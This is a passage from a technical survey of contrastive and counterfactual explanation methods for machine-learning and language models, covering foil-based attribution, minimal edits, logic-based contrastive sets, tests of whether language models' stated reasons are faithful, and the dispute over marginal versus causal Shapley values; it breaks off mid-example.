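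The design also favoured the contrastive scores. Students had to choose between two words, and the contrastive scores explained the choice between those two words, while the plain scores explained only one word's logit. The result supports using contrastive scores when the alternatives are already known, but it is not evidence that they would help someone predict the next word from the whole vocabulary.

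Yin and Neubig also used the scores to group foils, which needs no human judges. For a given prediction, they computed the explanation against each of 10,000 foils across 500 sentences and grouped the foils with similar explanations. When the prediction was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "man", one group contained mostly inanimate nouns, such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". In GPT-2's own word vectors, by contrast, the nearest neighbours of "she" include "he", "they" and "it". The groups suggest that the model uses similar parts of a sentence to make a whole class of choices, such as the gender of a pronoun.

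### When the foil makes little difference

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared plain and contrastive explanations of text classifiers and found much smaller effects. They used two sentiment datasets, biographies from five medical professions, and encyclopedia entries on eight classes of animals. For the biographies and animal entries, they trained small, medium and large versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. They scored words with the gradient norm, gradient times input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it.

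Plain and contrastive LRP scores selected almost the same words in positive and negative film reviews, with an agreement of 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes, evidence for one is already evidence against the other. In the simplest case, where a network's two logits always satisfy $z_Q = -z_P$, the difference $z_P - z_Q$ equals $2z_P$. The contrastive scores are then twice the plain ones, so the words are ranked in the same order.

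With more classes, the two kinds of explanation matched less closely, and how closely they matched depended heavily on the model. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the three sizes of each model, where 1 means both kinds of explanation rank the words in the same order.

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five medical professions | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
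| Eight animal classes | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

T5 has the lowest correlations on the professions, and it is the only one of the three models that writes its answer as text. It chooses its label from a whole vocabulary, as in the "barking" example, so a plain score can include evidence that some label should come next as well as evidence for the right one. RoBERTa and this study's version of GPT-2 choose from a short list. Eberle and colleagues also take their results as a sign that contrast helps most with models that generate text.

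Using only a few classes can also hide the difference between plain and contrastive explanations, because the classes are far apart in meaning. The word "dental" supports "dentist" against a psychologist, a nurse and a surgeon alike, so naming the foil adds little. Eberle and colleagues note that the result might differ with hundreds of labels that have similar meanings. Consistent with this, RoBERTa's plain and contrastive explanations were more alike when one profession scored clearly higher than the others, and less alike when two had close scores.

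The study also tested the claim that people explain by contrast. Crowd workers marked the words in 100 biographies that justified the given profession. Some answered a plain question, such as why the text describes the person as a surgeon, and others answered a contrastive one, such as why a surgeon rather than a physician. They marked about eight words for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. In one surgeon's biography, "medical degree" was marked only for the plain question. Yet agreement between the two groups was about as high as agreement within each group, and both groups' choices matched the models' plain and contrastive explanations about equally well. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

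Two details of the instructions weaken that conclusion. The guidelines told workers with the plain question that every biography came from one of five listed medical professions. They therefore had a contrast class even though the question did not mention one, and Miller's theory of unstated foils would predict similar answers. Workers with the contrastive question were explicitly told to leave out words that supported the other profession, which may account for part of the drop from eight words to four. Still, people did mark some words that do little to distinguish the listed professions, such as "medical degree", which fits a physician as well as a surgeon.

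### Diagnosing failures on realistic benchmarks

The clearest practical use for a foil is to explain why a model wrote a wrong token rather than a right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of small open language models on four standard benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (tasks that require a series of actions in simulated apps), MATH and EvalPlus (programming). The failures came from two Qwen3 models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and, for GAIA2, one with 4 billion.

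For each failure, Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the output went wrong. Four larger language models proposed candidates and people checked them. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative token that led back to a correct answer when substituted for the wrong one. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Tan and colleagues then used AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to the attention layers of language models, to attribute the difference between the two logits to the words of the prompt.

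Only about 21% of the failures yielded a usable pair of tokens (17.0% on GAIA2, 19.6% on EvalPlus, 20.8% on IFEval and 40.7% on MATH). The main obstacle was finding a foil. For around two thirds of the IFEval and GAIA2 failures, no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. On EvalPlus, identifying the first wrong token was an even bigger problem than finding a foil.

The scores often helped when a usable pair existed. In one IFEval task, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction had almost no influence against the comma in that model, but counted clearly against it in the 4-billion-parameter model. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks, though too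 much weight on irrelevant words was also frequent, especially in programming and GAIA2 tasks.

Tan and colleagues report that the word scores alone made the cause visible in most usable cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. In a closer analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the scores offered a clue in 34. If that proportion held for all usable pairs, word scores would explain about one in eight of the failures collected.

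Whether the scores explain a failure depends on what people accept as an explanation. Two annotators judged this for each case. Before they discussed their definitions, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases but only about half of the MATH and EvalPlus cases. Agreement rose to 88% on a later set of 34 EvalPlus cases.

A masking test provides evidence of faithfulness that doesn't rely on such judgements. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 words with AttnLRP's scores and 3.7 with those of a plain gradient method. The words AttnLRP scored highest therefore influenced the error. However, getting a model to abandon a wrong token is easier than getting it to produce the right one, and the test had no comparison with words masked at random.

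The choice of foil had a limited effect on the explanations. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the 10 words that most favoured the wrong token stayed the same. This suggests that much of the explanation in these cases concerned the wrong token itself rather than its comparison with a particular foil.

Tan and colleagues traced the logit difference through the layers, which helped explain some failures that the word scores had not. One prompt required the model to repeat a request and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of the opening brackets. The word scores gave no obvious reason for this error, since the prompt's brackets counted strongly against it. In the trace, the influence of the brackets overtook that of "First" at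 layer 16, but "First" regained the lead in several later layers.

Both methods left many MATH failures unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. The prompt contained all the necessary information, but the model got the arithmetic wrong. Tan and colleagues think that explaining this error would require tracing individual units inside the network. Comparing two tokens also works poorly when an answer goes wrong gradually over many steps, because there may be no single wrong token.

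## Which change to the input would have produced the other output?

A counterfactual explanation would give a prompt for which the model would have left the comma out. Word scores can show that "commas" had too little influence in the original prompt, but they don't provide such a prompt. Anyone who can run the model could check the counterfactual explanation by trying its prompt, without looking at the model's weights.

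### The nearest input with another output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose explaining a model's output by stating that it returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned $p'$ if those variables had taken other values while the rest stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the original ones.

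The idea of counterfactual explanation comes from the philosophy of knowledge, where one test of a belief is whether a person would still hold it if some fact were different. Someone may trust a stranger only because the stranger is a Capricorn. "If he had another star sign, you would not trust him" explains the trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. In the same way, a counterfactual explanation describes the model and requires no knowledge of causes in the world. It may therefore include a higher income without the change of career needed to earn it.

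The search for such an input is a minimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed input, and $y'$ is the score that $x'$ should receive. The first term penalises a score that differs from $y'$, the second penalises distance from $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

Suppose a lender computes $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, and an applicant has a score of 4 but needs 6. If $d$ adds up the absolute changes, the smallest change that reaches 6 is to raise $x_1$ by 1 and leave $x_2$ as it is. With $\lambda = 1$, the search stops 0.25 short of the target, because raising $x_1$ further would increase the distance by more than it reduced the penalty. With $\lambda = 25$, it stops 0.01 short. A program can therefore raise $\lambda$ until the score is close enough.

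The choice of distance $d$ matters more. If $d$ adds up squared changes instead, the smallest change that produces the other output raises $x_1$ by 0.8 and $x_2$ by 0.4. Squaring penalizes one large change more than many small ones with the same total, so in a model with hundreds of features the explanation could become a long list of tiny adjustments. Wachter and colleagues want changes to only a few variables, because people can read those. Units matter too, since a change of 1 in income could be one euro or a thousand euros. One remedy is to divide each change by how much that feature usually varies. No distance suits every purpose, and Wachter and colleagues say the choice should depend on the circumstances, such as what the person can change and what the law requires the lender to disclose.

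### What has to be there and what has to be missing

Doctors often justify a diagnosis partly by the symptoms a patient does not have. A cough, a cold and a fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but without sputum or chills, flu is more likely. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to neural networks. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough for the network to give the same output. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the output, so it must be absent for the network to give the original one.

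In one of their examples, a network recognises a handwritten 3. The pertinent positive consists of pixels that still look like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line near the top, which would turn the output into a 5. To find it, the method looks for an addition $\delta$ to the image $x$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot \max\Bigl\{ z_P(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq P} z_i(x+\delta),\; -\kappa \Bigr\} + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x+\delta - \mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

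The first term is the score of the original output $P$ minus the highest score among the other outputs. It shrinks as that gap closes, and stops shrinking once another output leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. The last uses an autoencoder (AE), a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on real digits tends to rebuild strange images badly, so the term penalises additions that don't look like handwriting. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. For the pertinent positive, $\delta$ contains only ink already in the image, the network receives $\delta$ alone, and the original output must still score highest.

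A pertinent negative, such as the missing line, supports "3" by being absent, whereas a pixel with a negative attribution score counts against "3" in the image as it stands. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation. However, Dhurandhar and colleagues' version only permits additions, and it accepts whichever other output is easiest to reach. Someone who asks "why 3 rather than 8?" may be shown a line that produces a 5. Replacing the strongest rival's logit in the first term with the logit of "8" would fix this.

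The pertinent positive gives a fairly weak guarantee. The network returns "3" for these pixels when all the others are black, but it might return something else if the others had different values.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried the method on digits, invoices with different fraud risks, and brain scans of people with and without autism. They used the autoencoder only for some of the digit explanations. They had too few brain scans to train one, and they considered any permitted combination of invoice values reasonable.

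### Editing text until the classifier gives the foil

Text needs a different kind of search because words can't be changed by small amounts. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) use a second network, the editor, to rewrite parts of a text until the classifier gives a chosen foil. In one reading-comprehension question, a letter says that the writer will meet Ann at the train station, and the classifier answers that Ann is travelling "by train". To explain why it did not answer "on foot", MiCE changes the letter so that the writer will meet her "at your home on foot".

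The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. Ross and colleagues first train it to connect its fillings with the classifier's labels. They mask 20% to 55% of the words in a training text, choosing those for which the label's logit has the steepest gradient, then put the label in front of the text and train T5 to restore the missing words. After this training, a "negative" label makes the editor more likely to fill the gaps in a film review with complaints.

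To explain a decision, the method puts the foil's label in front of the text instead. A binary search over the share of masked words, from 0% to 55%, looks for the smallest share that changes the output. At each of four levels, the editor generates 15 fillings and the classifier scores the resulting texts. If none of them produces the foil, the three that come closest go into another round, up to a total of three rounds. Each round after the first can therefore involve $3 \times 4 \times 15 = 180$ candidate texts.

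Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews with two labels, newsgroup posts with six topics, and multiple-choice reading questions. The foil was always the classifier's second most probable answer. The table gives edit size as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the text.

| Task | Edits that produced the foil | Edit size | Edit size with random masking | Edit size with an untrained editor |
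|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17% | 26% | 36% |
| Newsgroup posts | 99% | 26% | 38% | 42% |
| Reading questions | 92% | 33% | 44% | – |

Even the untrained editor changed the output to the foil for 99.5% of the film reviews, so changing the output is weak evidence that an edit is good. Training and gradient-based masking mainly made the edits smaller. Edits to the reading questions were still large, and when an edit rewrites a third of a passage, the reader has to work out which of the changes mattered.

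Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits to 76 film reviews with those of people who had rewritten the same reviews to reverse their true sentiment. The edits were of similar size (15% for people and 18% for MiCE), but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. MiCE may still be right when it differs from people, because it explains the classifier's behaviour, and the classifier may not judge sentiment from the same words as people do. In one case, MiCE got the classifier to label a glowing review negative by changing only its rating from 7/10 to 4/10.

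That edit suggested that the classifier relies on numerical ratings and may ignore the rest of the review. Because a single edit is evidence about only one review, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words and looked for words that it inserted or removed unusually often. The top five removals included "4/10" when the foil was positive, and "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when it was negative. These edits pointed to a shortcut that the classifier had learned from its training data.

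### Do the edits help people predict the model?

Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, add topic labels to such edits. Their method, CAT, masks the words with the highest attribution scores, replaces them with suggestions from the language model BERT, and scores each result for 42 topics with separately trained classifiers. It favours edits that clearly change the score of at least one topic but affect as few topics as possible. In the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders", which a classifier labelled science and technology, CAT replaced "file" with "tax", which changed the label to "business". The topic labels for this edit were entertainment and politics (added) and cryptography (removed).

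On 500 news headlines, CAT and MiCE both changed the label every time, but CAT made smaller edits, with an average edit size of 19% compared with 42% for MiCE. The choice of foil may explain part of the gap, since CAT can use whichever other label is easiest to reach.

Chemmengath and colleagues then ran two user studies with a total of 75 volunteers from data science, engineering or business analytics backgrounds. Participants saw each headline with an edited version and the label the classifier gave the edit. They then guessed the original headline's label from four news categories or answered "can't tell".

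| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 38 |
| Methods compared | CAT, CAT without topics, GYC | CAT, CAT without topics, MiCE, MiCE with an untrained editor |
| Headlines per method | 7 | 5 |
| Ratings per method | 1 | 1 |

GYC, an earlier method, generates a counterfactual by steering a language model. In the first study, participants guessed significantly more accurately with either version of CAT than with GYC. In the second, CAT also did better than MiCE, but MiCE came much closer to CAT than GYC had. Participants rated CAT highest for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability.

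These results compare kinds of edit, but they don't show that an edit helps at all, because no group saw the headlines without an explanation. People can often guess the label from the headline alone, since a decent classifier will usually label a report of a tennis match as sport. The edited headline's label also rules out one answer, since the original label must be different. One participant complained that the survey still offered that label as an answer.

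The topics may also be unfaithful to the model, because they come from classifiers that play no part in the decision being explained. A change in a topic score might have nothing to do with the change of label. When "The sink is chrome" became "The sink is rust colored", one topic classifier detected more "space". Chemmengath and colleagues explain this by the importance of rust in space exploration. Such explanations are easy to think up for almost any topic, and they tell us little about the model.

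### Explanations with a guarantee

A search that finds one small change doesn't prove that no smaller one exists. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of a MiCE edit might have been enough to produce the foil. Logic-based methods instead treat the model as a mathematical function and prove statements about every possible input.

Let the model $f$ give output $c$ for an input with feature values $v_1, \dots, v_m$. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, define two kinds of set. An abductive explanation is a set $X$ of features that fixes the output whatever the other features do:

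$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X, \text{ then } f(x) = c$$

A contrastive explanation, in this literature, is a set $Y$ of features whose change can alter the output while everything else stays the same:

$$\text{for some } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin Y, \text{ and } f(x) \neq c$$

Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped without losing the set's defining property, but another set with that property may have fewer features. "Contrastive set" is a safer name for the second kind, because it does not require a named foil and any other output will do. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition is simple to adapt to a chosen class. A contrastive set lists only which features to change, not their new values.

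Take a lender that approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income ($a$) and either savings ($b$) or a guarantor ($c$):

$$f = a \text{ AND } (b \text{ OR } c)$$

An applicant has an income, savings and a guarantor, so $a = b = c = 1$ and the loan is approved. Income and savings ensure approval with or without a guarantor, and income and a guarantor ensure it with or without savings, so the abductive sets are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$. Losing the income would lead to a refusal, and so would losing both the savings and the guarantor, but losing only one of those two would not. The contrastive sets are therefore $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$. A test that erased one feature at a time would find no effect of $b$ or $c$.

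Each family determines the other. The table shows which member each abductive set shares with each contrastive set.

| | $\{a\}$ | $\{b, c\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a, b\}$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| $\{a, c\}$ | $a$ | $c$ |

No cell is empty, so every abductive set "hits" every contrastive set. Each abductive set also needs both of its members, because it would miss $\{a\}$ without $a$ and $\{b, c\}$ without the other member. No other minimal set hits both contrastive sets. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$ are $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, which are exactly the contrastive sets.

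A set of features $X$ that fixes the output must overlap any set $Y$ that can alter the output. Otherwise, we could change $Y$ while holding $X$ constant, and the output would have to both change and stay the same. Conversely, if a set overlaps every contrastive set, the features outside it contain no contrastive set, so changing them cannot alter the output, and the set therefore fixes it. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this duality from a known result about inconsistent logical formulas.

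The duality has practical uses. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some abductive set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. Someone who wants to know whether gender can ever matter to a decision therefore needs to examine only one of the two kinds of set. Contrastive sets are usually the easier place to start. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can find all of a decision tree's contrastive sets in polynomial time. For neural networks, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends collecting contrastive sets first, then computing the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each. The second step is NP-hard, but existing solvers can often handle it.

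### How far the guarantees scale

Requiring a guarantee about every possible input can lead to uninformative answers. Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \geq x_2 + x_3$, and outputs 0 otherwise. At the point (1, 1, 1), a large enough change to any one feature alters the output, so the only abductive set contains all three. If the changes may add up to at most 1, however, the output can't change unless $x_1$ does (for example, by reaching 2), because $x_2 + x_3$ cannot rise above 3. The abductive set shrinks to $\{x_1\}$, which is also the only contrastive set, but the guarantee now covers only inputs near the original.

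Such a limit on distance also makes neural networks easier to analyse, because existing robustness verifiers can check whether any input within the limit changes the output while certain features stay fixed. A simple search has to run one check per feature, however, and each can be slow. Izza and Marques-Silva reduce the number of rounds by checking groups of features together and running up to 30 checks at once. They tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs, limiting how much any pixel could change and allowing four hours per test.

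| Network | Average size of contrastive set (pixels) | Average time with the new method | Tests where plain binary search ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small dense | 66 | 91 s | 35% |
| Digits, dense | 186 | 588 s | 20% |
| Digits, convolutional | 572 | 933 s | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 130 | 18 s | 100% |
| Traffic signs, dense | 216 | 68 s | 100% |

The new method finished every test. On the two dense digit networks, the runs that plain binary search finished took about as long on average (75 and 611 seconds), so the new method's main advantage there was reliability.

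The sizes of the contrastive sets are a bigger problem than the computation times. A digit image has 784 pixels, and for the convolutional network the average contrastive set contained 572 of them. Changing these pixels within the limit can provably alter the output, and changing any proper subset of them cannot. But a person who sees nearly three quarters of the image highlighted learns very little. These networks are also tiny compared with a language model, and the results give no reason to expect such proofs for large models soon.

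### Many answers, strange inputs and adversarial examples

A decision usually has several counterfactual explanations, and a single one can mislead. An applicant may learn that she would have got the loan if she were younger, when a higher deposit would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals. For example, an old expert system recommended a tax cut because of high inflation and a trade deficit, and they rewrite its advice to say that either lower inflation or no deficit would have changed the recommendation.

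A complete list of explanations would remove the arbitrariness, and logical methods can produce one in principle. But the list can be very long (Izza and Marques-Silva stopped at 100 sets per image), so someone still has to choose which few to show. A lender could choose only true explanations that leave out a sensitive feature.

Another objection is that the nearest input with a different output may be one that could never occur. Wachter and colleagues accept this for images. They write that the changed input has to come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. They thought counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could better describe what real images look like. The autoencoder in Dhurandhar and colleagues' method is one attempt to do this. For text, Ross and colleagues check that the edited version is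 about as predictable to a language model as the original.

Requiring strictly realistic inputs can hide a model's faults, though. A review that praises everything about a film and then awards it 4/10 is odd, but a filter that rejected it would have hidden how much the classifier relied on ratings. Realistic inputs suit an applicant who wants to know what to do next, while a developer looking for faults may learn more from unrealistic ones.

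The realism problem is worst for adversarial examples, which are inputs with barely noticeable changes that make a network give a different and usually wrong output. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a standard method for making them, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, so the result is a counterfactual. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that one of their contrastive sets exists within a given distance exactly when an adversarial example does. If faint noise changes a network's label for an image from "crow" to "magpie", the absence of that noise is a poor explanation of why the network originally chose "crow".

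Ross and colleagues reply that adversarial examples and contrastive edits have different purposes. An adversarial example is supposed to leave the true label unchanged, while a contrastive edit may change it, for example by replacing praise with complaints. Methods that only paraphrase a text are therefore not useful for making contrastive edits. But a single edit can be both, as with the review given a 4/10 rating, which most people would still call positive. Wachter and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the distance function, since most attack methods make small changes to many pixels rather than a readable change to a few.

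In the terms used earlier, an adversarial example is faithful but implausible. It is faithful because the network really would have given the other output. However, it describes the network's behaviour at an input that nobody is likely to send unless they are attacking the network, and it may reveal little about what the network relies on for other inputs.

### When a language model says why it rejected an option

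Language models produce contrastive explanations in words. For example, a model asked why it did not choose a candidate may answer that the candidate's profile doesn't mention a date of death. If the missing date contributed to the rejection, adding one should make the model more likely to choose that candidate. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems.

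Each question came with four or six candidates and a short profile of each. The model chose one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific reasons were plainly false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence stating it and asked again in a fresh conversation. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B answered *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its explanation was that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, borrowed from another film's profile, the answer changed to *The Hole in the Wall*. The sentence was untrue of that film, but this doesn't matter for the test because the model's explanation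 cited only the absence of the information.

Any insertion might draw attention to a profile, so Rastogi also added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the rejected candidate's profile. In two further conditions, he added the same two sentences to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. He also repeated each question without edits. The models ran without randomness, and all 1,264 repeats gave the original choice.

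The test had three parts. Part A used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four candidates per question (387 items). Part B used three other models, all based on Qwen (314 items). Part C used the first three models with six candidates (563 items). In the table, "25 : 7" means that in 25 items only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, and in 7 items only the second did. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the twelve comparisons, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

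| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 25 : 7 (0.021) | 10 : 6 (1.0) | 32 : 15 (0.15) |
| Missing fact vs irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 17 : 6 (0.24) | 13 : 4 (0.25) | 22 : 5 (0.017) |
| Missing fact, rejected vs unmentioned candidate | 34 : 18 (0.24) | 15 : 18 (1.0) | 51 : 25 (0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected vs unmentioned candidate | 19 : 9 (0.35) | 11 : 9 (1.0) | 36 : 9 (0.0008) |

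The first row is the most direct test of the stated reason. All three parts show an effect in the expected direction, but only Part A's is significant, and it stays significant when any one of its models is left out. The effect is also small. In 25 of about 380 usable items, supplying the fact made a difference that the irrelevant sentence did not.

Rastogi designed the experiment mainly for the second row. If a model really relies on a date of death, stating one should help any candidate that lacks it. This comparison failed in Part A and succeeded in Part C only when Mistral was included. The clearest result in the table is that, in Part C, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile. The rejected candidate tends to be the model's second choice, so a small disturbance may be enough to make the model choose it. Without the irrelevant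 sentences as a control, some of these switches would have looked like evidence for the stated reasons.

Other differences between the two sentences could explain part of the effect. The sentence with the missing fact usually read more naturally in its new place. Among the third of items where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the Part A result for the rejected candidate was no longer significant. A new date can also change the correct answer to a question about dates, although in Part A the effect was larger for questions that weren't about dates.

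An early version of the program that extracted the model's choice from each response picked the option the model had just rejected in 17% of the responses that could be checked. This error would have made six of the twelve comparisons significant instead of four. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether a model's stated reason caused its original decision.

A stricter requirement is that the model itself supply the changed input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked language models for counterfactual explanations of their own decisions and found a trade-off between validity (the change alters the model's output) and minimality (the change is no larger than necessary). Without further instruction, the models tended to give counterfactuals that were valid but trivial. For example, a hypothetical model that refused a loan to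 someone earning 30,000 a year might give an income of a million as its counterfactual. The model probably would approve that income, but the applicant still doesn't know whether 35,000 would have been enough.

To find the smallest change that would alter its answer, a model would have to predict its own answer to the changed input. Mayne and colleagues found that models do not do this unprompted, and that telling them to do it in their reasoning did not significantly improve the results. MiCE avoids the problem by running the classifier on every candidate edit. A language model's own counterfactuals can be checked the same way, by putting the changed input into a new conversation and seeing whether the answer changes.

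## How is the causal effect of an input or a concept measured?

Rerunning a model on a changed input gives the exact effect of that change on the model's output, but it doesn't show how the other inputs would have changed in real life. For example, if a lender's program reads income and savings as separate numbers, an experimenter can raise income and leave savings alone. In practice, a higher income usually leads to higher savings, so an actual rise in an applicant's income could change the program's output by a different amount.

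### The dispute over Shapley values

Confusing the program with the world can give credit to an input that the model ignores. For Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the features in $S$, but approximate it with values drawn from background data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. With $X_R$ for the missing features, the two versions are:

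$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_R) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_R)]$$

The conditional version draws the missing features from cases that resemble this one. The marginal version draws them from all cases. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the model is $f = x_1$, and the two features are always equal, both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the other half. For the input (1, 1), the results are:

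| | No feature known | $x_1$ known | $x_2$ known | Both known | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The conditional version gives $x_2$ half of the credit even though the model never uses it, because learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the features of the real person or object from the inputs to the program. Setting one input doesn't change the others, so they keep their usual distribution, and the marginal version correctly measures the effect of intervening on the program's inputs. Computing it doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world.

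In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object that marginal Shapley values leave out indirect effects. In their example, a model takes season and temperature as inputs but predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Season still affects rentals, because it affects the temperature. Yet marginal Shapley values give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in winter as for one in autumn, even though 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues appeal to a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They define $v(S)$ as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)]$, where the intervention takes place in the world and the remaining features respond to it.

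Suppose the yearly average is 10 degrees, the normal temperature is 4 degrees for the winter day and 15 for the autumn day, and the model predicts 10 more rentals for each additional degree. On both days, the model predicts 30 more rentals than average.

| | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | −30 | +60 | +25 | +5 |
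| Causal, season always first | −60 | +90 | +50 | −20 |

The method also splits each score into a direct and an indirect effect. Suppose the features in $S$ already have their values and feature $i$ comes next, with $X_R$ now standing for the features still unset after that:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid \text{do}(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \text{do}(x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid \text{do}(x_S, x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid \text{do}(x_S)]$$

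The direct effect of a feature is the change in the model's expected prediction when the feature's value is set and the unset features keep their old distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. If season is set first, its direct effect is 0, because the model ignores it, and its indirect effect on the winter day is −60. If temperature is set first, both effects of season are 0. Averaged over the two orders, the total effect of season is −30, all of it indirect.

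These scores depend on which features cause which, and that may not be possible to determine from the data. If the model predicted hotel bookings from season and ignored temperature, the two features could have the same joint distribution as before. But setting the temperature would not change the season, so temperature would get a causal score of zero, even though conditional Shapley values would still give it credit.

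Always putting causes before their effects, as in the table's last row, also has a drawback, because the declared order can change the scores even when neither input influences the other. For example, if a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1, each input scores 1/4 when the output is 1. Declaring that $x_1$ comes before $x_2$ changes the scores to 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$.

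Janzing and colleagues' argument is stronger when an auditor wants to know whether a program reads an applicant's gender, because only marginal Shapley values are guaranteed to give an unused input a score of zero. But the marginal scores for gender would miss any effect it had on the decision through career breaks. Causal Shapley values can detect that effect if the auditor knows how gender affects careers.

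### Advice to a rejected applicant

The same distinction affects what a lender should tell a rejected applicant. Suppose the model approves an application if income plus twice the savings is at least 10. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2 scores 8 and asks how much more she would have to earn.

If her savings stay at 2, her income must rise by 2, to 6. This is the answer that a nearest-input counterfactual gives if only income may change. But suppose savings depend on income:

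$$I := U_I, \qquad S := \tfrac{1}{2} I + U_S$$

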